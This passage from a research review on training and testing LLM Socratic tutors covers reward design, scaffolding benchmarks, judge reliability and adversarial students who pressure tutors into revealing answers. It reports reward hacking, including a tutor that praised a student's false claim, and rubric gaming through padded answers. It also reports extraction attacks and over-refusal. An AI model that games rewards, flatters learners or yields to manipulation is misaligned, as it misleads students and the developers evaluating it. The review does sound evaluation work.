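| Adding separate normalisation | 84.7 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| Adding rounding | 84.7 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| Adding the turn penalty | 89.3 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning without separate normalisation raised metacognition by 33 points but slightly lowered leakage control. Adding separate normalisation raised leakage control by more than 10 points, its largest effect on any dimension. This supports the team's claim that a single combined reward can neglect some goals.

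The turn penalty more than halved the length of lessons but lowered guidance scores by nearly five points and adaptivity scores by about three. Accuracy and leakage control improved, perhaps because the tutor has fewer chances to make a mistake or reveal too much in a shorter conversation.

The team also tested the finished tutor with the simulated students from MathDial and SocraticLM.

| Simulated student | Base model | PEARL | Gain |
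|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
| MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |

PEARL's judge scored these lessons too. The gains suggest the tutor didn't just learn to exploit one simulator's quirks. But all three students are language models that usually answer correctly, so the test doesn't show how the tutor would handle a child who keeps making the same mistake.

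### Training and testing on the same dimensions

The team calls Gemini-3.1-Pro an independent evaluator, but PEARL's judge was trained on labels from Gemini-3-Pro, the evaluator's predecessor. The judge and the evaluator may therefore share preferences that teachers don't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from a different model family and checking whether their scores diverge during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only when all three agree that it is.

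PEARL's published scores allow a rough version of the first check. The training judge rated the base model 10.5 points higher than Gemini-3.1-Pro did, and the finished tutor 8.7 points higher. This average gap shrank, so it gives no sign that the tutor learned to exploit its training judge. For Socratic guidance, however, the gap grew from 6.0 to 11.3 points. The training judge also ranked PEARL slightly above GPT-5.1, while Gemini-3.1-Pro and the teachers both ranked GPT-5.1 higher.

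Changing the judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), for example, trained a small model to answer patients' medical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. The model's score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge scored both, so the difference came from the criteria. The model had learned to earn easy points by writing long answers, which could obscure the one piece of advice that mattered. The paper then grouped the same criteria so that all those in a group had to be met, which recovered about a third of the loss.

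A high score on one of PEARL's dimensions can also make up for a low score on another, so a lesson that leaks the answer can still get a high reward for being short, friendly and accurate. None of the eight dimensions measures whether the student can solve the next problem alone, so a tutor could improve on all eight without getting better at teaching students to do that. The teachers' preference for PEARL over its base model is the best evidence in the paper, because teachers could consider qualities the rubric leaves out. But they were judging lessons with a simulated student, and nobody tested a real student afterwards.

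### One point for each of five qualities

*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* also uses a rubric as the reward, but in a much simpler way. Its main system chooses topics, but the team also used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to hold the Socratic conversation itself. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge read each conversation and gave one point for each of the five LearnLM rubric categories it met, such as active learning and metacognition. The reward was the total, from 0 to 5.

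The tutor learned to open turn after turn with formulaic lines such as "That's great to hear! You mentioned that you're...". The team called this reward hacking and decided not to deploy the model. In one conversation, the tutor replies "That's a great insight!" when the student wrongly claims that Pythagoras' theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle from two of its sides.

None of the five points depends on accuracy. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* uses the term *agreeable inaccuracy* for cases where the tutor affirms or fails to correct a student's false statement. GPT-4.1 found 40 of these in the trained tutor's conversations and 83 in SocraticLM's. The trained tutor had the lowest rate of the six models tested, at 0.27 per thousand words, compared with 0.62 for SocraticLM. The untrained Qwen model had a rate of 1.47, but that came from a single error in 679 words.

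PEARL's reward includes accuracy, and its judge was trained to assess lessons. PEARL also differs from this experiment in its starting model, simulated student and way of combining scores, so it's unclear which difference prevents the formulaic replies. The PEARL paper also doesn't report how often its tutor repeats phrases.

### A judge that sees the teacher's reply

*TACT* instead helps its judge by showing it how a real teacher replied. Its data comes from 260 real English lessons held over text chat. The tutor sees the conversation up to a teacher's turn and writes the next message. The judge also sees two things hidden from the tutor, the teacher's actual message and labels for the strategies the teacher used. The labels come from a list of 13 strategies that includes giving a hint and correcting directly.

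This helps in a subject where a good tutor should sometimes supply the answer. In one example, a student learning to talk about probability describes the chance of rolling a double six as "low". The real teacher offers a sentence with a gap, "It is very ___ that you will get a double six." The untrained model writes "The chances of rolling a double six are low" and asks the student to say it. The judge criticises this reply because it leaves the student no part of the sentence to work out. If the label had been direct correction, a complete sentence could have been right.

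*TACT* scores each reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities: choice of teaching move, learner agency, accuracy about English, tone and concision. It rescales those scores to between 0 and 1, averages them, and adds smaller terms for things like format and signs of the right strategy. A reply that leaks or helps too much loses a full point, which is enough to cancel a perfect average on the five qualities. In PEARL, leakage is only one of eight equally weighted dimensions.

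The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and tested it at 78 points in real lessons. Replies that gave away the answer or helped too much fell from 35% to 3%, and the overall score rose from 0.63 to 0.83. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached only 0.66, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Learner agency improved more (from 0.52 to 0.80) than the choice of teaching move (from 0.52 to 0.69), on which several larger models scored higher. As with PEARL, it was easier to teach the model to hold back than to choose a good teaching move.

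DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the judge in both training and testing, and the team lists the close link between its training and its benchmark as a limitation. The team also ran a blind study in which 50 English learners held short conversations with four tutors. The learners gave the trained tutor an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for its base model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, both much larger, scored 5.47 and 5.45 but were rated slightly higher for helping learners correct themselves. The study collected learners' opinions of the tutors and didn't measure what they learned.

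### A penalty that seemed to backfire

TACT's heavy penalty went along with a large fall in leakage. In July 2026, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, reported the opposite result for HeuristicEdu, a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 797 dialogues, about half of them reconstructed from a question-and-answer platform used in 14 schools, and then trained it with GRPO on a reward they had written by hand:

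reward = 0.4 × cognitive depth + 0.4 × engagement − 0.2 × directness

Cognitive depth compares the child's question with the tutor's reply on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of thinking from remembering to creating. A model judge assigns each a level, and the score is the difference between the two levels divided by five. Engagement measures surface features that tended to precede follow-up questions from children, such as analogies and rhetorical questions. Directness is the share of listed key scientific terms that the tutor uses before the child does.

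Suppose a child asks why the sky is blue, and the reply is two levels above the question, scores 0.5 for engagement and uses one of two listed terms. The reward is 0.16 for the level, plus 0.20 for engagement, minus 0.10 for the listed term, or 0.26. A tutor could explain that air scatters blue light more than red, which gives away the answer, and still avoid the penalty by leaving out the listed terms.

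The team tested each version on 30 new questions, allowing up to four rounds of conversation with a simulated child. A conversation counted as a success if the child stated the central idea and the tutor never used a listed term.

| Tutor | Success | Leaked a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with a Socratic instruction | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After SFT | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| After SFT and GRPO, with the directness penalty | 43.3% | 23.3% |
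| After SFT and GRPO, without the penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |

The hand-written reward worked best without its penalty; with it, the tutor had fewer successes and more leaks. Wang and colleagues think the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, so the tutor lost precise words it could have used as hints. They also suggest that the penalty conflicted with the engagement reward, which favours rich language. This could explain the fall in successes, but not why a tutor discouraged from using scientific terms would leak more of them.

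Chance could plausibly explain the gap, which is six successes and three leaks out of 30 questions. The team puts the uncertainty in each success rate at about 10 percentage points. Its search over reward weights casts further doubt on the result. The search scored each trial as the success rate minus half the leak rate, and every trial with a directness weight of at least 0.2 and an engagement weight of at most 0.4 scored below zero. The version with the penalty in the table has exactly those two weights but scored 0.317. Unless the search trials ran under different conditions, scores differed more between similar settings than between the versions with and without the penalty, which were 0.25 apart.

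## Testing whether a tutor's questions help the student

HeuristicEdu's engagement score rewarded rhetorical questions, even though the child isn't expected to answer them. Any test based only on the form of a sentence has this weakness, so some newer tests check what a question requires of the student and whether it suits that student.

### Four checks on a question

*EduFair-Bench* records how many of a tutor's turns contain a question mark, but treats the number as neither good nor bad. It has a separate label for whether a turn is *scaffolded*, which annotators decide in four steps:

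1. Does the turn contain a question or an explicit task for the student? If not, it fails.
2. Is the question specific, meaning that it targets a particular calculation, concept or step of reasoning? If not, it fails.
3. Does the tutor answer it in the same turn? If so, it fails.
4. Does it move the student meaningfully towards the solution? If so, it passes.

The fourth step rules out questions that only make small talk about the topic. In a problem about heart disease, "Have you heard of the coronary arteries?" fails, but "What happens when the coronary arteries get blocked?" passes.

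*REAT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded scale instead. The REAT tutor looks up advice distilled from earlier lessons before it replies, and a GPT-5 judge scores its scaffolding from 0 to 4. A 4 means the student makes the key inference alone, and a 0 means the tutor gives the answer or the full solution. A 2 means *pseudo-scaffolding*, where the tutor asks a question and immediately answers it, or narrows the reasoning so much that little remains for the student to work out.

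The table shows both methods applied to the four replies about the shirt and to a fifth, in which the tutor answers its own question: "Which price does the shop charge the tax on? The reduced one, $30." The REAT scores are based on an interpretation of the REAT scale.

| Reply | Question or task? | Specific? | Left to the student? | Advances? | Scaffolded? | Leaks? | REAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
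| Bare answer | No | – | – | – | No | Yes | 0 |
| Recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Vague question | Yes | No | – | – | No | No | Unclear |
| Tax question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Self-answered question | Yes | Yes | No | – | No | Yes | 2 |

The recipe passes all four steps because it sets a specific task and leaves the student to carry it out. Only the leakage label flags it, which is a good reason for *EduFair-Bench* to label scaffolding and leakage independently. "What is 25% of $40?" would also pass the four steps, although that calculation isn't where this student went wrong. A third label covers that case by recording whether the tutor's reply targets the student's error. A productive question has to do well on all three labels in the same turn, so separate averages for each label don't measure how often a tutor asks one.

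REAT's scale has a different gap because it runs from good guidance to too much, with no obvious place for a vague question that offers too little. That question should lose marks on a separate REAT score for identifying what the student is confused about. A tutor that keeps rewording a failed approach loses marks on another score, for adapting. If the student answers the tax question with "the $40", a tutor that just rephrases the question would probably get no more than 2 out of 4 on that score.

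Zhou and colleagues also found that advice has to fit the student closely. When they chose at random from the advice that matched the student's general state, the tutor scored lower than with no advice.

### GuideEval: one conversation, two students

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) test this fit directly in *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, using a benchmark called GuideEval. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built SocraticLM.) GuideEval changes only the student's last message in a conversation. After the tax question, for example, the student might say "the $30" in one version and "the $40" in the other, and a good tutor should reply differently to each.

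The team started from 7,899 conversations between learners and a model on a Socratic tutoring platform, and set 800 aside for testing. Annotators corrected factual errors in the tutor's messages, then labelled each student message with one of four states:

- *accurate*, for a correct answer
- *erroneous*, for a wrong answer
- *comprehension*, for a message such as "I get it"
- *confusion*, for a message such as "I'm lost"

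Wrong answers were scarcer than right ones, so the team made more by editing right answers. It also wrote confused versions of messages that expressed understanding, and vice versa. The resulting 5,177 test cases were split fairly evenly between the four states. The edits make comparisons clean, but like SocraTeach's altered numbers, they may not reflect real misconceptions.

The tested model writes the next tutor message, and GPT-4o-mini scores it on three measures. *Perception* is whether the tutor recognises that the student is right or wrong. An explicit judgement gets 1, a hint gets 0.5 and a misjudgement gets 0. *Orchestration* is 1 if the tutor moves a successful student forward or gives a struggling one suitable new help, and 0 otherwise. *Elicitation* is the depth of the question, with 0 for no question, 1 for recall, 2 for calculation and 3 for reasoning or transfer. The tutor should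 ask deeper questions when the student is doing well and easier ones when the student is struggling.

| Model | Recognises a right answer | Recognises a wrong answer | Helps after a wrong answer | Helps after confusion | Depth after a right answer | Depth after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 2.20 | 2.03 |
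| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 2.14 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| SocraticLM (GLM-4-9B version) | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 1.33 | 1.35 |

All the models tested handled correct answers better than wrong ones. GPT-4.1 asked the deepest questions after correct answers but made them only slightly easier after wrong ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted its questions more. Most models were also better at helping a student who said "I'm lost" than one who confidently gave a wrong answer, where the tutor has to spot the problem itself. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

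The low scores for recognising wrong answers look worse than they are, because a tutor gets full marks only if it says outright that the answer is wrong. The tax question only hints at this, so it would get 0.5. A tutor that always let students discover their own mistakes could never average more than 0.5. GPT-4.1's 0.43 therefore doesn't mean that it missed 57% of the errors.

SocraticLM's 0.14 can't be explained this way. Even if every point it earned came from hints, it reacted to at most 28% of the wrong answers, whereas it noticed 83% in its developers' own test. It did worse than GLM-4-9B, the model it was built from, on every measure of recognition or help except recognizing right answers. The test conditions may explain part of the drop, because GuideEval's tutoring prompt lacks the correct answer and worked solution that SocraticLM had in training. But a student's own homework often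 comes without a worked solution too.

### What GuideEval rewards

One of GuideEval's failure cases shows that a specific question can still be useless. Four children share five pieces of chocolate equally, and a student says that each gets "one fourth". Qwen3-32B calls this "interesting" and asks what fraction each child gets if they share one piece. The student will probably say one fourth again, which is right for the fifth piece, but the student has apparently forgotten the other four. The question could pass all four steps in *EduFair-Bench* because it is specific and concerns a real part of the solution.

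GuideEval's measure of depth has the opposite flaw for the shirt problem. Its examples of the deepest questions include asking the student for a new solution method. "What could you do differently?" asks for almost the same thing, so this vague question could score a 3. The tax question might score only a 1 if the judge thinks it just asks the student to notice a condition. Depth measures the kind of thinking a question invites, which the student may have no way to begin.

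GuideEval also has no penalty for leakage. When a student has just answered correctly, the tutor can earn the point for progress even by stating the final answer. A tutor tuned to these scores could learn to correct mistakes by explaining them.

### Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's replies

Liu and colleagues then used the remaining conversations to train Qwen3-8B. They had DeepSeek-R1 write about 50,000 tutor replies. Before each reply, R1 had to write notes on what the previous question was for, whether the student had answered correctly, and which strategy to use.

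Fine-tuning on the replies alone weakened the model's teaching strategy. Fine-tuning on the notes as well gave the largest gains in most cases, especially in telling right answers from wrong ones. This is probably because a reply shows what the tutor did but not the judgement behind it. If R1 tells one student "Good, now find the tax" and asks another to look at the tax again, the notes record that the first student was right and the second was wrong. The model learns to judge the student's answer before choosing what to say.

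DPO also helped. Each pair contrasted a reply written for one state with one written for the opposite state, so the model could learn to praise "the $30" but not "the $40". The team first filtered these pairs with GuideEval's own scoring rules, so the model was trained on the test's criteria.

R1's instructions also match the test closely. When a student is wrong, R1 must state the mistake, explain its cause and "correct it immediately", then ask something easier. In the shirt problem, R1 could tell the student that the tax applies to $30 and then ask for 10% of $30. That reply would do well on perception and orchestration and obey R1's rule against giving the final answer, but it would reveal the only step the student was missing. The team didn't report leakage before and after training, so some of the improvement may have come from explaining more.

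### Students who don't answer the question

Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, examined how often real students respond to the tutor, as GuideEval's confused student does. They compared nine collections of tutoring chats, four used in benchmarks and five from chatbots that students had used in practice. The counts for each collection add up to 9,098 scored chats, although the total in the abstract is 9,490.

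GPT-5-mini gave each turn two scores. The first rates the tutor's scaffolding from 1 to 5, based on whether the tutor withholds the answer, targets the student's difficulty and asks a guiding question. The second, *student uptake*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the student follows the tutor's lead. After the tax question, a student who says "the $30" gets 1, one who instead asks how percentages work gets −0.5, and one who writes "just give me the price" gets −1.

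| Collection | Tutor | Student | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human | Model | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | Human | Mixed | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k (school mathematics) | Human | Human | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS (school literacy) | Model | Model | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA (Khan Academy mathematics) | Model told to scaffold | Human | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U (university English writing) | Model told to scaffold | Human | 2.43 | 0.36 |
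| StemChat (university science and engineering) | Model told to scaffold | Human | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat (university programming) | Ordinary chatbot | Human | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat (university mathematics) | Ordinary chatbot | Human | 1.41 | −0.07 |

The first four collections are the ones used in benchmarks, and their students mostly do what the tutor suggests. Students followed suggestions much less consistently in RECIPE4U and StemChat, even though developers had told both chatbots to guide students. CoMTA's students behave more like those in the benchmarks, but its chats were selected as examples of effective tutoring.

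Simulation can't be the whole cause of the mismatch, because QATD2k's students are real and their uptake is as high as that of MathDial's simulated student. Like the LearnLM team, Neagu and colleagues suggest that students feel less obliged to go along with a chatbot than with a human tutor. This is plausible, but the groups also differ in other ways. The benchmark students are at school level and the tutor starts the conversation, whereas most students in the practical chats are at university and start by asking what they want to know.

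Among the chatbots told to scaffold, more scaffolding went with more uptake, with a correlation of 0.35. The team calls the link negligible, which seems a little strong for this group, but the direction of cause is unclear. In one StemChat conversation, the tutor asks guiding questions until the student demands the answer, then reveals it. The scaffolding and uptake scores both fall, but the student's behaviour changes first.

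A model tuned to benchmark scores gets plenty of practice at following up an answer but very little at handling "just tell me", because the student in benchmark conversations nearly always responds. Faced with that request, the tutor might repeat its question or give in at once, and neither would lower its score on a test that never includes the situation. Preference pairs built from MathDial contain the same cooperative conversations, and reinforcement learning with a cooperative simulated student leaves the same gap.

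Real chats also don't keep to one problem. Students in StemChat, StudyChat and MathsChat left and came back after long gaps, sometimes to ask about another topic. A tutor trained on short, continuous lessons could easily return to the shirt problem the student had finished with the day before.

High uptake isn't always better than low uptake. A student who replies "I don't know" to the tax question gets the full 1 for following, despite having done no reasoning. A student who asks how percentages work gets −0.5, though that may be what the student needs to know. Neagu and colleagues accept that their score doesn't measure whether uptake leads to learning.

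### How far to trust the judges

All of these scores come from language models, and the researchers checked them in different ways.

| Score | Judge | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EduFair-Bench*, scaffolding | gpt-oss-120b | Agreement with three researchers' labels | 0.79 (maximum 1) |
| GuideEval, all measures | GPT-4o-mini | Same label as human annotators | 89–97% |
| REAT, overall scoring | GPT-5 | Three graduate students found the scores reasonable | 78% |
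| Neagu and colleagues, scaffolding | GPT-5-mini | Higher score for the reply labelled better | 94% |
| Neagu and colleagues, uptake | GPT-5-mini | Two raters agreed with the scores for a chat | 79% |

None of these results shows agreement with practising teachers. REAT's graduate students had worked in education, *EduFair-Bench* used researchers, and the other two papers don't describe their annotators as teachers. The closest evidence is still PEARL's 82% agreement with experienced teachers on whole lessons.

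The percentages also measure different things. The 94% comes from MathTutorBench's training pairs, many of which are easy because the worse reply is text from a worked solution. For uptake and REAT, people saw the judge's score and said whether they accepted it, which tends to produce more agreement than scoring independently. REAT's three annotators accepted 66%, 75% and 93% of the scores, and the one who accepted 93% could not answer "uncertain".

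*EduFair-Bench* compared independent labels, and its judge's agreement with the researchers came close to the 0.81 they reached among themselves. But in the paper's published sample conversation, the judge disagreed with the humans twice, both times over a turn where the tutor answered its own question and the judge still gave credit for asking it. If this is common, the judge is weakest at the third step, which catches pseudo-scaffolding.

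The judge's instructions are also stricter than the annotators' on leakage. Annotators allow a hint about the direction of reasoning. The judge must count a hint as leakage if it leaves only one possible next thought, and must choose leakage when the case is unclear. The judge might therefore mark the tax question as leakage, though the annotators probably would not.

### When a question is the wrong move

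Counting questions still has some use. A program can count them exactly, without a judge's expense or biases, and a tutor that never asks anything isn't teaching Socratically. If a new version of a tutor asks half as many questions, its developers should find out why. But training a tutor on the count would reward the vague question and the one the tutor answered itself as much as the tax question.

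A deeper objection, which also applies to the better measures, is that a question can only help a student who has something to reason from. The tax question assumes that the student knows, or can work out, that shops charge tax on what the customer pays. A child who has never heard of sales tax can't derive this from the numbers 40, 25 and 10. Asking the question more simply won't help, and the child may end up guessing until the tutor seems pleased.

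GuideEval takes this into account when a student says they are confused. A tutor that replies only "Which part don't you understand?" gets 0 for orchestration, and so does one that just encourages the student to think. The tutor has to add something, such as a definition, an example or a simpler explanation. In one failure, a student is confused about which numbers equal their own reciprocals. DeepSeek-V3 asks for the reciprocal of *a*, which is harder than what the student had failed to follow.

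*EduFair-Bench* would give no credit for scaffolding to a reply that only explains, whatever the student knew, because the reply contains no question or task. The two tests can therefore rank the same pair of replies in opposite orders. Neither test measured which reply taught students more, so neither can show which ranking is right.

Neagu and colleagues also consider a student who has already worked on a problem for hours. A guiding question that would have been welcome at the start may now only frustrate them. The team draws on research that separates asking for enough help to continue from asking someone else to do the task. Both requests may use the same words. "What do I do with the tax?" could come from a student who has tried everything or one who hasn't read the problem. The team therefore wants tutors and tests to use information from outside the chat, such as the student's earlier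 attempts and time spent.

If a student doesn't know the rule, the tutor could state it and leave the student some work to do: "Shops charge tax on the price after the discount. So which part of your calculation has to change?" This probably counts as a leak under *EduFair-Bench*'s rules, because it supplies a step in the reasoning. But the student still has to find where the 15% came from, and can use the rule on the next shirt.

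## Testing whether a tutor gives the answer away under pressure

The simulated students in most tests rarely demand the answer, so those tests don't show whether a tutor would refuse to give it. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, April 2026) tested tutors against students who wanted only the answer.

### Two ways for the answer to come out

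The team used 240 word problems from GSM8K, with 60 at each of four levels of difficulty. Each tutor's instructions included the correct answer, told it never to reveal that answer, and warned that the student would try to get it by persuasion. A conversation ended as soon as either side stated the answer, which gives two measures:

- *Tutor leakage* is the share of conversations in which the tutor states the final answer.
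- *Student leakage* is the share in which the student states it, typically by following the tutor's hints.

A program searched each message for the digits of the answer, and Llama 3.1 70B then judged whether each match was a real leak. This method misses a message that gives the steps for working out the shirt's final price but never states the price.

The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team first only instructed it to extract the answer, but it did this badly and often started solving the problem with the tutor, much like the cooperative students in other tests. The team then fine-tuned the same model on conversations about 1,000 other problems, in which scripted student messages applied one of six kinds of pressure at each turn.

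| Tutor | Tutor leakage, instructed student | Tutor leakage, trained student | Student leakage, instructed student | Student leakage, trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 34% | 64% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 70% | 75% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 82% | 61% | 2% |

With the instructed student, Qwen2.5-32B leaked the answer least often of the three tutors, but with the trained student it leaked twice as often as Llama. A low leak rate with a cooperative student therefore doesn't show which tutor would leak less under pressure.

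One reason is that the cooperative conversations are short, and many end before the tutor has faced much pressure. The instructed student gave the answer in three-quarters of its conversations with Qwen2.5-32B, after fewer than six turns on average. When that tutor leaked the answer to the trained student, it took nearly eleven turns.

Conversations that end when the student gives the answer leave the tutor less time to leak it, so a rough correction is to exclude them. Qwen2.5-32B then leaked the answer in 16% of conversations with the instructed student and 72% with the trained one. Llama's rates were 28% and 35%, so most of its apparent rise from 10% to 34% may come from having more time to leak. The correction is rough because the remaining conversations probably involve harder problems.

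Student leakage is harder to interpret. It occurs if the tutor asks which price the shop charges the tax on and the student works out $33, but also if the tutor lists the steps and the student does the two calculations. Tutor leakage is zero in both cases. A student who could have solved the problem alone produces the same result. With Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor, student leakage rose from 47% on the hardest problems to 78% on the easiest, which suggests that the student often needed little help. The team's formal description also includes the correct answer in the student's prompt. If the student did have it, the tutor may not have contributed to some of its correct answers.

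### Tutors trained to teach

Zhao and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had trained as tutors. TutorRL-7B had been trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaks, but only with a cooperative student. It gave the trained student the answer in 83% of conversations, compared with 82% for the Qwen model it was built from. It leaked later, though, after an average of 8.7 turns compared with 6.3. SocraticLM and a model fine-tuned on MathDial each leaked in 70% of conversations, with SocraticLM leaking after fewer than three turns on average.

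How often a tutor gives the answer away also depends on the kind of pressure. In a separate test with scripted messages, inventing a reason for the tutor to reveal the answer was most effective, working 74% of the time on average across six tutors. Emotional pressure was least effective, at 47%. Plain demands got the answer from Qwen2.5-32B only 6% of the time, but from Qwen2.5-7B 77% of the time. A developer who tested the larger model only with plain demands would wrongly conclude that it rarely gives answers away.

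Two simple defences greatly reduced leakage without further training. In one, the tutor reasons privately about how to guide the student before it replies. In the other, a second model checks the reply for the answer, and a third rewrites the reply if necessary. The table shows tutor leakage with the trained student.

| Tutor | No defence | Private reasoning | Check and rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
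| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

The largest Qwen model leaked the answer about as often as the smallest until the team added a defence, so size alone doesn't make a tutor robust. GPT-5 leaked only 4.6% of the time without a defence. But in one conversation it gave the student a narrow range of whole numbers for the answer, such as between 9 and 11. The team didn't count this as a leak because GPT-5 hadn't stated the answer. The team also left measuring the quality of hints to future work, so a tutor with a defence could score well while giving hints like this one or no useful help.

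The trained student also got the tutor to leak answers outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 88% of conversations about multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and philosophy, and in 88% about programming exercises. Private reasoning cut these rates to 10% and 41%. In programming, the tutor often started with guidance, then gave an outline of the program, then pieces of code, and finally joined the pieces into a working solution.

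### When good tutoring breaks down

*Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, from July 2026, defines *scaffolding collapse* as a gradual failure in which a tutor starts out Socratically but gives up under sustained pressure. A tutor can collapse in five ways: it reveals the answer, explains too much, stops asking questions, ignores a misconception, or drops the role of tutor.

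To show a model both good and failed tutoring, the team collected 500 good dialogues, 100 each in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry and biology. The science dialogues were mostly not Socratic, so Qwen3.6-27B rewrote the tutor's side. The same model then wrote five failed versions of every good dialogue. It played both a student who pressured the tutor and a tutor that had to fail in one specified way at a specified turn. Software rules, a model judge and human experts checked the failures.

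The team matched the good and failed versions turn by turn and made a preference pair from every tutor turn up to the failure. This produced 7,022 pairs, 4,212 of them for training. The tutor first gives in at only one turn in each failed version, so at most 2,500 of the pairs can include that turn. In the others, the "worse" reply comes from a tutor that hasn't failed yet, and it may be a good question.

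Training partly compensates by giving each pair a weight:

w = 1 + c + (T − τ + 1) / T

Here T is the number of turns in the dialogue, τ is the turn at which the tutor fails, and c is 1 for the pair at that turn and 0 for earlier pairs. In a ten-turn dialogue that fails at turn 4, the failing pair gets a weight of 2.7 and each earlier pair gets 1.7. If the tutor fails at turn 9 instead, the failing pair gets 2.2, because less of the dialogue is left after the failure.

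The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the good replies and kept a frozen copy. It then continued training with three losses together: SFT on the good replies, DPO with these weights, and a third loss that acts on the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. The team averaged the hidden states for good replies and for failed ones, and took the direction from the first average to the second. For each pair, it measured how far apart the two replies were along that direction. The third loss is based on

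max(0, p_ref − p)²

where p is the distance in the model being trained and p_ref is the distance in the frozen copy. If the distance shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, the penalty is 0.04. If it grows, there is no penalty. The team applied this to four layers in which the hidden states had moved towards the failed average, often by the tutor turn before the collapse.

In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played a student who kept asking for the answer for up to 16 turns, and GPT-5.1 judged each reply. The table gives results on 100 mathematics problems. *Over-refusal* means the tutor refused a legitimate request for help or became too defensive to be useful. EULER is a small model that other researchers fine-tuned for Socratic tutoring.

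| Tutor | Collapsed | Average turn of collapse | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a Socratic instruction | 68% | 7.1 | 6% |
| SocraticLM | 89% | 2.4 | 4% |
| TutorRL-7B | 42% | 7.1 | 3% |
| EULER | 38% | 6.7 | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B after the new training | 32% | 9.4 | 2% |

In the other four subjects, the new tutor collapsed in 24% to 31% of dialogues. In mathematics, its collapse rate fell most against direct requests (from 68% to 32%) and attempts to extract the answer bit by bit (from 61% to 31%). The rate fell by only 8 to 10 points against false claims of understanding, emotional pressure and attempts to change the tutor's role. With 100 problems, these smaller drops could be due to chance.

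The new loss on hidden states did little to prevent collapse. On 200 validation problems, adding it lowered the collapse rate from 37.5% to 36%, a difference of three problems. But it delayed collapse from turn 4.3 to turn 7.8 on average and cut over-refusal from 14.5% to 6%.

These rates also depend heavily on the judge. On the validation problems, the collapse rate was 36% with GPT-5.1 as the judge, 52% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 84.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 87% with Doubao-Seed-1.8. The team chose GPT-5.1 because its rate was close to the 35.2% found by three human experts. That is sensible, but similar rates don't show that GPT-5.1 and the experts flagged the same dialogues as collapsed.

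The student in this test was told to pressure the tutor but wasn't trained to, although it could adapt after feedback from the judge. TutorRL-7B collapsed in 42% of these dialogues, but it leaked the answer in 83% of its dialogues with Zhao and colleagues' trained student, even though collapse includes more kinds of failure than leaking. The new tutor's 32% collapse rate could therefore be much higher with a student that is better at applying pressure.

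### What withholding costs a student who is stuck

The collapse judge fails any reply without a guiding question, so a tutor that stops to explain a definition the student doesn't know can fail. In one sample conversation, the student describes the right method in the first message, and the tutor spends six turns asking about it before giving the result. The judge marks only the seventh turn as a failure. A real student who knew the method and was just nervous about the arithmetic might have given up by then.

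Neither team specifies when the tutor should explain. Zhao and colleagues limit their study to settings such as homework and assessments, where giving the full answer is undesirable. The stated aim of the collapse study was to prevent collapse, not to improve tutoring overall.

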